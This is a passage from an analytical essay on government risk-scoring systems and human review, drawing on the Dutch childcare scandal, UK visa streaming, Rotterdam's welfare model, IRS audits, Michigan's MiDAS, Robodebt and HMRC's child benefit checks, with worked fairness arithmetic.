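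Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who did these checks were not told why an application had scored high. An official who does not know what to look for can go through the whole application or ask the parents for all their paperwork. Both take longer than checking one doubtful entry, and a family asked for every contract and receipt is more likely to be missing one.

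Between 2016 and 2018, the model included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as a factor. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. An official who could see that nationality had raised a score might have disregarded that part of it or complained about the model. But officials saw only that a family was high risk, not the reasons. Authority to override the score would have been of little use to them because they could not tell what was wrong with it.

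Many of the worst harms came from a separate team's investigations into childcare agencies that it suspected of helping parents to commit fraud. The authorities then treated the agencies' customers as suspects too, whether or not the model had given them a high score. In 2014, officials investigating a childminding agency in Eindhoven stopped the benefits of hundreds of families without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017.

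The debts were so large because the tax administration read the law strictly. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and those who could not prove that they had paid their full share could lose the benefit for the whole year. For example, a family with a bill of €10,000 might receive €9,000 in benefit and owe the other €1,000 itself. If the parents could prove payments of only €800, the tax administration could demand the entire €9,000 back because of the missing €200. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019.

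The officials who checked applications therefore lacked information. Those who recovered the money could not ask for a proportionate amount, because their agency and the courts then understood the law as not allowing it. A clear explanation beside each score might have spared some families an unnecessary check, but it would not have reduced the €9,000 debt.

### Flagged tax returns in Germany

German tax officials have much clearer powers. The Fiscal Code, the general tax statute, has regulated risk management systems since 2017. Tax offices may use these systems to decide which returns need a closer look, and may issue an assessment entirely by computer if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. If the system selects a return for examination, an official must examine it.

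The statute also guards against some weaknesses of flags. Tax offices must select enough returns at random for a full examination by an official, which gives them a chance to find errors that the system does not look for. Officials must also be able to choose returns that the system has not flagged, and the authorities must review the system regularly. The details of the system stay secret where publishing them would endanger the even and lawful collection of tax.

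The flags can also point the official to a particular entry, such as unusually high work expenses, and the official can ask the taxpayer for receipts. In principle, German officials therefore have the information and authority that were missing in the Dutch case.

Officials who have a duty to examine a return may not have time to do it properly. Germany's Federal Court of Audit reported to parliament in 2012 that tax offices were still not applying the law correctly and evenly to employees' returns, although the states had by then introduced risk management. The report predates the current statute, and its finding for employees' returns as a whole can't show how often officials cleared a flag without a proper look. Lack of time is still the most likely weak point, given the staff shortage that such systems are meant to ease. An official with a full queue can formally meet the duty by opening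 the return, reading the flag and accepting the figure as it stands. To check whether the official actually examined the return, an auditor has to go back to it and ask for the receipts.

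## Whether the sorting settles the outcome before an official looks

German tax officials must examine every return the system flags, but they may never see most of the others. Even if they examined each flagged return perfectly, the system would still have determined which taxpayers had to produce receipts and which mistakes went unnoticed. A critic can therefore accept that officials fairly judge every case they see and still argue that the sorting decides much of what happens to people.

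### The argument about sorting in stages

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, make this argument about what they call multi-stage profiling, in which a computer sorts people before an official decides, or between several decisions. They write about the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions and raise five difficulties in applying it. Two of these are mainly legal, namely where in the process the decision lies and whether an effect counts if it could happen but hasn't. The other three concern how the sorting works:

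- **Some people get no human judgment.** An agency may have officials review most cases properly while the computer alone deals with a particular group.
- **An early step can rule out an outcome.** If a computer shortlists 20 of 200 applicants for a flat, officials can choose fairly among the 20, but the other 180 have already lost.
- **The last step attracts the attention.** An agency or court that checks only whether an official signed may overlook the steps that determined what the official could decide.

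Two years earlier, Binns (2019) had told lawyers in a talk, *Explaining algorithms and automation*, that an automated first stage may determine which officials assess a case. Even if a person makes every decision, the computer then "determines the type and quality of human judgement" that each applicant gets.

The person affected often can't object to this early sorting. In a 2022 review of Binns and Veale's article for the online law journal Jotwell, Mireille Hildebrandt points out that the sorting happens in systems largely invisible to the people they sort. Joan Pryce can appeal if she is refused help with her rent, but she can hardly challenge a place in the queue that she doesn't know about.

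SyRI, a Dutch government system, combined data from several agencies to look for possible welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), a Dutch court found that submitting a risk report about someone significantly affected that person, although it had no legal effect. This finding conflicts with agencies' argument that a flag does nothing until an official acts on it. The court did not decide whether the report was an automated decision.

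### What careful officials cannot correct

Suppose a city receives 10,000 claims, of which 300 are wrong. Its system flags 1,000 claims, and 150 of those are wrong. The score is useful because 15 percent of the flagged claims are wrong, compared with 3 percent of all claims.

Officials then examine each flagged claim and get nine out of ten right. They reduce or refuse 135 of the 150 wrong claims, but they also mistakenly act against 85 of the 850 sound ones:

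| | Wrong claims | Sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and officials act against the claimant | 135 | 85 |
| Flagged, and officials pay in full | 15 | 765 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 8,850 |

Of the officials' 220 adverse decisions, 85 (39 percent) are mistaken. The share is high because sound claims greatly outnumber wrong ones even among the flagged claims, so a small error rate on sound claims produces many mistakes. An audit of the flagged claims would correctly show the city that officials were right 90 percent of the time, but this would mean little to the 85 people they wrongly decided against.

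The other 150 wrong claims go straight to payment, so hiring better officials wouldn't help with these. Officials who never made a mistake would clear all 850 sound claims but still find only half of the wrong ones.

Now suppose that one group, perhaps lone parents, makes up 20 percent of claimants but 40 percent of those flagged. Officials treat everyone alike once the system has flagged them, and the share of wrong claims among the flagged is also the same for both groups. For a member of either group, the chance of a mistaken decision is:

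chance = share of the group flagged × share of flagged claims that are sound × share of those that officials wrongly act against

The system flags 400 of the group's 2,000 members, or 20 percent, and 600 of the other 8,000 claimants, or 7.5 percent. The chance of a mistaken decision is therefore 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.10 = 1.7 percent for the group and 0.075 × 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.64 percent for everyone else. Members of the group face mistaken decisions about 2.7 times as often, even though no official has treated them differently.

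An auditor who compared only the officials' decisions would find no discrimination, because the whole difference comes from the flagging. But we can't tell from these figures whether the flagging was unjustified. The group might make more mistakes on its forms, in which case a good score would flag it more often.

### Red, amber and green visa applications

The UK's sorting of visa applications is a useful test because an official decided every application, so any effect of the sorting had to come from how officials treated the different categories. The UK processed about 2.9 million applications in the year to March 2016, most of them for visits. Canada, which also sorts visa applications by computer, handles very large numbers too.

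From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green for low risk, amber for medium and red for high. By 2018 a standard version of the tool gave points for the applicant's nationality and other factors such as age, occupation, sponsor, reason for travel and travel history. It also used a year of data on immigration abuse, such as visitors breaking their visa conditions.

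The rating affected how much time an application got. Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, reported the number of decisions that managers expected from each trained officer per day. Bolt was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who examines the Home Office's work and reports to Parliament. The figures for visitor visas in Croydon, with the time per decision worked out for a seven-hour day, were:

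| Rating | Expected decisions per day | Time per decision | Granted in January and February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | under 6 minutes | 96% |
| Amber | 35 | 12 minutes | 81% |
| Red | 25 | about 17 minutes | 49% |

It makes sense to spend more time on difficult applications. For amber and red ones, officers might verify documents, telephone an employer or interview the person the applicant planned to visit. These checks could confirm an honest applicant's account, but they also gave officers more chances to find a reason to refuse. In Istanbul, officers averaged 137 decisions a day each in November 2016, which left just over three minutes per decision.

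The rating could also determine who made the decision. When inspectors returned in 2019, the Sheffield office was giving green and amber student applications to junior staff and red ones to more senior officers. New officers in Croydon started with green applications. Binns, whose talk cites the 2017 inspection, described this effect.

Managers also had to review decisions that went against the rating, mainly refusals of green applications and grants of red ones. By 2019 an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application but not to refuse one. As with ICE's risk tool, officials had to satisfy a supervisor if they went against the computer's assessment, but usually not if they followed it.

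In two months at Croydon, officers granted about 13,100 green applications and refused about 3,300 red ones, and none of these decisions needed a manager's review except as part of wider quality checks. The office's five managers already had more than enough work with the roughly 3,600 decisions that went against the rating. A red applicant who was wrongly refused was therefore unlikely to have the refusal reviewed by a manager.

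### Whether the ratings decided visa applications

Bolt warned in 2017 that the streaming tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool". Officers might look for evidence that fitted the rating and give too little weight to other evidence. When inspectors disputed some decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions. The Home Office strongly rejected the criticism and said the rating was only an indication of risk.

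The grant rates support both sides. Officers granted nearly half of the red visitor applications in Croydon, so they did not treat a red rating as a refusal. They granted 72 percent of red applications to settle in the UK but only 62.5 percent of amber ones, which is hard to explain if they were simply following the colours.

The concern with green applications is too little scrutiny, so a green rating might have come closer to settling the outcome than a red one did. In *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, Bolt (2020) reported that, for visitors from Africa, 99.5 percent of green applications were granted, compared with 55 percent of red ones. He watched an officer grant two linked red applications after checking the evidence, and was satisfied that officers assessed red applications individually. He was less sure that they did so with green ones, because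 daily targets were high and capacity for checks was limited.

The grant rates don't show how much of the gap between red and green was due to the rating. Some red applications were probably weaker, and officers would have refused more of them under any system. To measure the rating's effect, we would need to compare the outcomes of similar applications that were given different colours.

The Home Office once created such a comparison by accident. Staff in Croydon told inspectors that someone had temporarily deleted a question from the tool, and the tool then rated some applications amber that it would normally have rated green. Officers had to do extra work on those applications. If officers also refused more of them than usual, the amber rating or the extra scrutiny probably caused the increase. Bolt's report gives no refusal rates for those applications.

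Refusals could also influence later ratings. Internal guidance from 2017 listed previous refusals and grant rates among the "building blocks" of the streaming system, and the Home Office updated the tool with feedback from officers. It is not clear how much weight refusals had.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and in both groups 100 applications are weak enough to refuse. Applicants from the first country get a red rating, and officers, who have 17 minutes for each application, find 90 of the weak ones. Applicants from the second get a green rating, and officers, who have six minutes for each, find 40. The refusal rates are 9 percent and 4 percent. If these rates go into the next version of the tool, it will rate the first country as more than twice as risky, although the two groups are equally reliable and every refusal was correct.

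The Home Office did have some outside information, since breaches of visa conditions happen after an applicant has arrived. But records of those breaches can also depend on where enforcement officers look. Staff guidance said that refusals of green applications "should be minimal" if the tool was working properly. Few refusals, like rare overrides elsewhere, could also mean officers didn't look closely.

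### What replaced the visa ratings

The Home Office agreed to drop the streaming tool in August 2020 after a legal challenge by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights campaign group. Critics had said the system gave "speedy boarding for white people" (Kapadia, 2025, *Immigration AI in 2025*). The department promised not to use nationality in the replacement and to assess its effects on equality. Because the department dropped the tool, the court did not rule on whether the ratings had influenced officers too much.

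The promise removed an input, but the sorting continued. The Electronic Immigration Network (EIN) reports that the Home Office replaced the tool with an "interim workflow routing solution". The visitor unit had over 1,400 staff and processed more than 1.29 million applications in the first nine months of 2022, so it still needed a way to divide up the work.

The immigration inspectorate (ICIBI) visited the unit around the end of that year and concluded in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that the new system appeared to comply with equality law. This is reassuring about the direct use of nationality. But a lawful system can still give some applicants much less time or send them to less experienced staff, so the quality of officials' judgment remains in question.

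### Rotterdam's ranked list of welfare recipients

In Rotterdam, unlike in the visa system, most people got no review. The model that Lighthouse Reports obtained ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. The city referred people in the top 10 percent for investigation, selecting about 1,000 of them a year on average. Officials decided what to do about the people referred, but mistakes by recipients ranked lower went unnoticed unless the city found them another way.

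An investigation could be much more intrusive than a question about a rent form. Some people only had to provide documents, such as bank statements, but others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there. Even if an official later cleared them, these people had already been through the visit.

The model was trained on records of people whom the city had already investigated. Each person was labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and "yes fraud" also covered honest mistakes. The inputs included age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood, relationships and caseworkers' opinions. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how a caseworker might record signs of low self-esteem, which a colleague would probably read as vulnerability but the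 model would treat as grounds for suspicion.

Officials therefore influenced the outcome both before and after the sorting. The caseworker used judgment in writing the comment but, unlike a Polish job-centre clerk who steered an interview, may not have known what the comment could lead to.

Lighthouse Reports tested the model for two kinds of disparity. The first test compares how often the model rates people in different groups as high risk. The groups are equal if:

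P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 1) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 0)

Here *d* = 1 means a high-risk rating, and *G* shows whether the person belongs to the group. In the 10,000-claim example, the two sides are 20 percent and 7.5 percent, so the system fails the test.

A difference of this kind may have an indirect cause. Women might score higher than men because the women in the data were younger, for instance. The second test therefore holds the other characteristics, *C*, constant:

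P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 1, *C* = *c*) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 0, *C* = *c*)

To test how gender affected the scores, the journalists made two copies of the data, with everyone's gender set to male in one and female in the other. They scored both copies and compared the results. Since nothing else about each person had changed, any difference came from the gender entry. They did the same with the other inputs.

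They found that the model gave higher scores to women, young people, parents, people who lived with others, and people with financial problems or addictions. Weak Dutch language skills also raised scores. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

These tests show whom the model picked out, but not whether it wrongly picked out people from some groups more often than others. The city refused to say which people rated high-risk had broken the rules, so the journalists could not compare error rates. They also had only the training data, which did not represent all recipients. They got similar results with artificial data, but they had modelled it on the training data.

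The model's overall performance makes the disparities harder to defend. The city's own evaluation found it only 50 percent better at predicting fraud than random selection. If a score that weak sorted the 10,000 claims, 45 of the 1,000 it flagged would be wrong, instead of 150. Officials with the same skill as before would act correctly against about 40 people and mistakenly against about 95, so 70 percent of their adverse decisions would be mistakes. The share would rise because the weaker score sends them more correct claims and fewer wrong ones.

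Rotterdam had written code to check whether groups such as women were over-represented among the high scores, but told the journalists it had not used that code. The city stopped using the model in 2021, after similar internal assessments found bias that it could not remove.

A flag does not always lead to an investigation. In Denmark, a national data unit uses models to flag possible benefit fraud for local authorities. According to Lighthouse Reports, Copenhagen selected only 13 percent of the flagged cases for further investigation. Officials there dropped the rest before the flags could do much harm to the people concerned, but they still chose from the unit's list, so the unit influenced whom they considered.

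### The UK benefits department's models

Staff who check advance payments don't see the score from the DWP's model or know which requests came from it, so excessive trust in a computer can't explain any unequal results.

The department's figures for claimants aged 55 to 65 and those aged 35 to 44 show how far staff corrected the sorting. Multiplying the older group's relative flagging rate by its relative refusal rate once flagged gives its relative chance of a flag followed by a refusal:

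2.8 × 0.58 ≈ 1.6

Staff had therefore removed much of the difference, but older people were still about 1.6 times as likely to have a request flagged and then refused. These figures don't show how common fraud was in each age group, so some of the remaining difference may have been justified.

Staff would have less influence over who gets checked. Suppose they refused half of the younger group's flagged requests and therefore 29 percent of the older group's. Older people would then be about four times as likely to have a request that the model flagged and staff later approved. For most of them, this would mean a delay of about a day. That is far less serious than a home visit in Rotterdam, but it still matters to someone who needs the money for food.

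Currie and Spring report that an earlier fairness analysis, which the department released under freedom of information law, found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Justice Gap's *AI fraud detection system under fire for bias against vulnerable groups* quotes the department's February 2024 review as finding a "statistically significant outcome disparity", and says that the model disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities. Nationality and ethnicity are different characteristics, so a finding of bias by one does not establish bias by the other.

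The department has also worked on models for claims already in payment. Currie and Spring found four pilot models that looked for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing errors and undeclared savings. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department was testing an AI model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review. The department said staff would make all the decisions, while critics worried about bias, secrecy and the stress on claimants.

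In these reviews, known as Targeted Case Reviews, staff check whether a claim is still correct. A claimant the model doesn't select may keep receiving the wrong amount, and one it does select has to go through a check even if the claim is right. So the assurance about staff applies after a claim is selected, but the model would influence which claims are selected.

The department has not given the UK Parliament the figures that would help to judge this. The member who asked in October about referrals by its models also asked for referral rates and outcomes by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The department's reply gave none of these figures. It described the department's efforts against fraud, which included extending Targeted Case Reviews to more claims at risk of being incorrect, and put fraud at 2.2 percent, down from a peak of 3.0 percent.

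To evaluate the new test, the department would need to compare the claims the model chose with a random sample, as it does for advances, and publish the results by group. It would also need to count the reviews that found nothing wrong. Otherwise a model could appear successful because it found many errors, even if one group went through most of the unnecessary reviews.

### Audit rates for Black taxpayers in the United States

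The classifiers who screen tax returns for the IRS can decide against an audit before it begins, which is a better safeguard than a review that starts after the person has had to answer questions. But the classifiers work down from the highest DIF score, so they are unlikely to see a return with a serious mistake and a low score.

The IRS uses other software to choose many of the returns it audits that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers that is largest for those with children. Software does most of this selecting before any official becomes involved. The IRS usually conducts these audits by post. Claimants have to prove, for example, that a child lived with them, and often lose the credit if they do not reply.

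In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated taxpayers' race from names and addresses, because the IRS does not record it. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for other taxpayers. An important source of the gap was a difference in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit.

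Individual prejudice is unlikely to explain the gap, because it arose largely when software with no data on race selected returns for audit. To look for other explanations, the researchers used tax data to simulate what would happen if the IRS chose returns with different aims. If it tried to find the most unpaid tax, it would not audit Black claimants of the credit more often than others. But the audit rate for Black claimants tended to rise if the agency focused on wrongly claimed credits rather than all unpaid tax, or tried to avoid audits that led to no change in the return.

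An agency might reasonably adopt either aim, since audits that find nothing trouble honest people and wrongly paid credits cost public money. But the study suggests that this choice, made once by the people who design the selection, could affect Black taxpayers more than anything the auditors did later. An auditor assigned a claimant's file can judge the documents fairly, but can't audit someone else instead.

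In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial work supported the finding that it audited Black taxpayers at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest. That September he announced that the IRS would carry out far fewer postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and some similar credits, and change how it selected Earned Income Tax Credit returns for audit. Both changes dealt with selection, not with how auditors handled the cases they received.

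If the IRS conducted fewer audits of this kind, fewer Black taxpayers would face one, even if the software stayed the same. But the ratio between groups' audit rates might not fall. If the IRS audited 3 percent of one group and 1 percent of another and then halved both rates, the first group would still face audits three times as often.

### What random selection would reveal

Defenders of risk scoring reasonably reply that an agency without scores would still have to choose cases, and that any way of choosing them has such effects. An agency that relies on tip-offs will investigate people with hostile neighbours, and one that relies on officials' hunches may investigate the kinds of people those officials distrust.

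Checking everyone could be worse overall, though it would be fairer between groups. If officials with the same error rates examined all 10,000 claims in the example, they would catch 270 of the 300 wrong ones, but they would wrongly act against 970 people with sound claims instead of 85. It would also take ten times as many staff.

Choosing 1,000 claims at random would avoid the extra burden on one group, except for differences due to chance. But only about 30 of those claims would be wrong, and officials would catch 27 of them and wrongly act against 97 people. Using the score finds five times as many wrong claims and leads to slightly fewer mistaken decisions, so the city has a strong reason to use it for most of its checks.

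Even so, some random selection would tell the city things that it can't learn from flagged claims. The group that makes up 20 percent of claimants and 40 percent of those flagged could be in either of these situations:

| | Wrong claims in the group | Wrong claims among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Both make mistakes equally often | 60, all flagged | 240, of which 90 flagged |
| The group makes mistakes more often | 120, of which 60 flagged | 180, of which 90 flagged |

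Officials would see the same flagged claims in both cases, because the cases differ only in the claims that nobody checked. In the first, the system catches every mistake in the group but misses most mistakes outside it, so the extra flags are hard to justify. In the second, it catches half of the mistakes both inside and outside the group, and the group's higher flagging rate matches its higher error rate.

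A random sample includes some of these. If the city examined 1,000 random claims, about 200 would come from the group. The city would expect about six of those to be wrong in the first situation and 12 in the second. Chance could easily hide a difference that small, so the city would need to combine several samples or include more people from the group. Researchers could then also estimate how many wrong claims the score misses.

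Random checks would also provide training data on mistakes by people the model rates as low risk. The IRS has long audited some returns at random to learn about taxpayers' mistakes in general, and German tax offices must also check some at random. However, random checks subject honest people to scrutiny without a specific reason, which is easier to defend for a short request for documents than for a home visit.

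Finding that the flags match the error rates would not settle whether the system is fair. In the second situation above, people in the group who made no mistake would still face a mistaken decision nearly three times as often as people outside it who made none, because others in their group got their forms wrong. Some people will accept this for the sake of an accurate score, and others will think an agency should give up some accuracy to avoid it.

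To measure the effect of its visa ratings, the Home Office would have had to hide the rating from officers for a random share of applications and have them spend the same amount of time on each. A random sample alone would not have been enough, because officers already decided every application. If officers granted more red applications or fewer green ones than usual when the rating was hidden, the department would have known that the ratings changed decisions, and by how much.

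## Whether review by an official catches the errors

The best measure we have of how well officials catch errors comes from agencies that rechecked their past decisions, usually after a scandal. A recheck can count the wrong decisions that officials signed off on. But agencies tend to reopen only the cases decided against someone, so the figures leave out the errors that officials stopped. The results also depend on who has to supply missing evidence.

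### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system, MiDAS, to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. According to Gilman, the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit.

MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years for discrepancies. When it found one, it put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of these people no longer claimed benefits and had no reason to log in, and the agency did not write, email or phone to tell them about the questionnaire. If a claimant did not reply, or gave an answer that the system treated as an admission, MiDAS recorded fraud. The claimant's right to benefits ended at once, and the agency demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest.

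Many of the discrepancies came from averaging. Suppose a cook earns $800 a week for eight weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining five weeks of the quarter. The employer reports wages of $6,400 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is about $492 a week, so the cook appears to have earned money in all five weeks of the claim.

The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015 and then began to recheck them. The Associated Press (2017) reported that it had reviewed 22,427 of these findings and overturned 20,965. This is the origin of the 93 percent error rate that people usually quote for Michigan. The agency later reviewed every fraud penalty from the period that nobody had appealed, including those that staff had worked on. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of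 fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

So although Gilman describes the system as working without any human involvement, investigators handled more than a third of these cases.

When the agency reversed a case, it withdrew the accusation of fraud, but the claimant had not always been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to commit fraud. The distinction mattered to them because an honest mistake would not have justified a fraud penalty.

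### What Michigan's investigators added

Findings that went through an investigator were wrong about half as often as the others. We can't tell from this how much, if at all, human review reduced errors, because we don't know how the agency chose which cases to refer or how many accusations investigators dropped.

Suppose the computer sends investigators 1,000 accusations, of which 850 are wrong, the same share as among the computer-only findings. If the investigators uphold all 150 sound accusations and 44 percent of everything they uphold is wrong, they must have upheld about 118 wrong ones:

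118 ÷ (118 + 150) = 0.44

The investigators would then have stopped 732 of the 850 wrong accusations, or 86 percent. But the published figures would also fit if the agency had referred only its stronger cases, 44 percent of which were wrong, and the investigators had approved every one without stopping any mistakes.

The reasons for the reversals tell us more about what investigators missed. Partway through the review, the agency had reversed 6,872 findings that involved staff. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons:

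| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The finding rested on averaged quarterly wages | 72% |
| Staff reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There was no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeal body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

The agency's own practice was to average wages across weeks, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator who followed that practice carefully would therefore have confirmed the mistake. More time or more scepticism towards computers would not have helped much unless the investigator had also asked the employer for week-by-week wages.

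During the recheck, the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. Some of the people it cleared may have worked while claiming. Part of the high reversal rate therefore reflects a change in the burden of proof, since the agency had originally treated a lack of evidence as a reason to find fraud.

### The lawsuits in Michigan

The settlement of a federal lawsuit made the new arrangements binding. Under the settlement, described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency must make reasonable attempts to contact claimants, obtain wage records that it can match to particular weeks, and wait for the result of an appeal before collecting a debt. Staff must review each potential fraud case. The agency thus took on the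 task of gathering some of the evidence that it had left claimants to provide. Gilman reports that litigation continues over whether the agency has kept to the agreement.

Another group of claimants sued over the lack of a fair process. Their case led to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). According to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*, the decision allows people in most circumstances to seek money from the state when a state officer violates their rights under the Michigan constitution. The claimants settled for $20 million. They had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

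In a separate case, two private contractors paid $120,000 and $60,000, and the courts dismissed the claims against individual state officials. The state also agreed to pay $55 million to settle a suit by people who had to repay alleged fraud debts while their appeals were pending. That settlement was awaiting approval in April 2025.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's welfare authorities made a similar mistake with averages between 2015 and 2019, in a debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme compared the income people reported each fortnight while on benefits with the annual income in their tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

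If a student earned A$26,000 in ten fortnights and then claimed benefits for the other 16, averaging would make it appear that they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. Unlike a risk score, the average replaced the missing fortnightly earnings and produced a specific debt.

Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch normally investigated it and could require an employer to supply pay records. The scheme removed most of this work. Recipients had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier, to show that the average was wrong. Gilman lists this shift in the burden of proof among the features the Australian, Dutch and Michigan systems shared.

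In November 2019, the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone, and the following year it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. It did so because of the method used to calculate them, without establishing what each person had earned, so the figure is not a count of people who owed nothing.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and found that it had been neither fair nor legal. It heard from staff who had recognised the problem years earlier. One of them, a compliance officer named Colleen Taylor, warned managers in 2017 that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe. She also took her concerns to the head of the department, but the scheme continued. Michigan's investigators may not have seen that averaging was wrong, but Taylor did, and she had no power to stop it. Her case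 supports the critics' claim that officials can judge a system correctly and still be unable to act.

### Child benefit and travel records in the UK

HMRC, the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but may have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so someone who moves abroad can keep receiving the money for years. To find such people, HMRC asked the Home Office to compare HMRC's list of claimants with airline passenger data and identify those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks.

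HMRC knew that the data included people who had booked a flight but never boarded, and left out people who flew abroad and came home by ferry or train. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who lost her payments over a flight she had missed because her child had a seizure at the departure gate.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff first checked payroll tax records. If these showed that a claimant still had a job in the UK, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying. Otherwise, it suspended the payments and asked for proof of residence.

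HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025 without this early check. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the payroll records too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. It moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only later. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

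HMRC maintains that these decisions were not automated. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, HMRC said that staff made each suspension manually, using guidance and taking other circumstances into account. A few other checks remained, such as whether the claimant had died or was a government employee posted abroad. But staff no longer looked first at the record most likely to show that a claimant still lived in the UK.

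Claimants then had a month to prove where they lived. HMRC asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family's doctor. For travel to most European countries, HMRC sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. An internal HMRC document obtained by The Detail said that suspending payments would protect public money and prompt people to get in touch.

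In mid-October, as calls from claimants increased, HMRC realised that something was wrong. It soon brought back a simpler payroll check, restored many payments automatically and let people confirm by phone that they were eligible. The National Audit Office compared the results with those of the pilot:

| | Pilot, 2024 | Expansion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
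| Found eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Timing of the payroll check | Before payments stopped | After payments stopped |

In the expansion, 59 percent of the people who lost their payments were eligible or passed the payroll check. By the end of July 2026, this was true of about 14,400 people, or 61 percent, according to a letter to parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). In Northern Ireland, it was true of 744 of 826 people, or 90 percent. Many people there fly home to Dublin and cross the land border, so the travel data showed them leaving but not coming back.

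### How much the payroll check was worth

In the table, 14,156 people in the expansion were eligible or passed the missing check, which accounted for 5,327 of them, or 38 percent. If HMRC had run the check first, these families would probably have kept their payments throughout.

But HMRC would still have suspended the other 18,467 claimants, and 8,829 of them, or 48 percent, later proved eligible. Even in the pilot, with experienced staff and the early check, 39 percent of the people whose payments HMRC stopped turned out to be eligible. HMRC considered the pilot a success because its other child benefit investigations found fraud or error in only 50 percent of cases. The early check was valuable but far from sufficient, partly because it could not help people without an employer, such as the self-employed.

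These figures are imprecise because the simpler check was more generous to claimants than the original one, and HMRC thinks that letting people confirm their eligibility by phone led it to accept more of them. Some of the people it cleared may not have been eligible.

Also, some of the people HMRC found ineligible may in fact have been eligible. In January 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reported that about 5,600 claimants had not replied and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. HMRC's count of ineligible people then rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. A family might not reply because it has emigrated, but also because it never received the letter.

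Treating a failure to reply as proof of ineligibility can make a flag look more accurate than it is. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, 600 of whom are eligible. If 60 of the eligible people do not answer its letter and the agency ends their benefit, it will record 460 correct flags instead of 400. A letter that is harder to answer will make the flag look even more accurate, because more eligible people will fail to reply.

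HMRC also miscounted the cases it had cleared. It first told MPs that it had restored payments to 17,048 people by the end of December, but later reported that it had found about 12,800 eligible by then. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of an earlier letter from Marks, explains that the first reports had wrongly included cases HMRC assessed but never opened.

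HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, with the payroll check done first. It now gives people at least a month to respond before it suspends payments, and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of the claimants ineligible. Slightly more than half of these flags were therefore still false positives, but an eligible family that replies in time no longer loses money while HMRC decides.

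### Ration cards in Telangana

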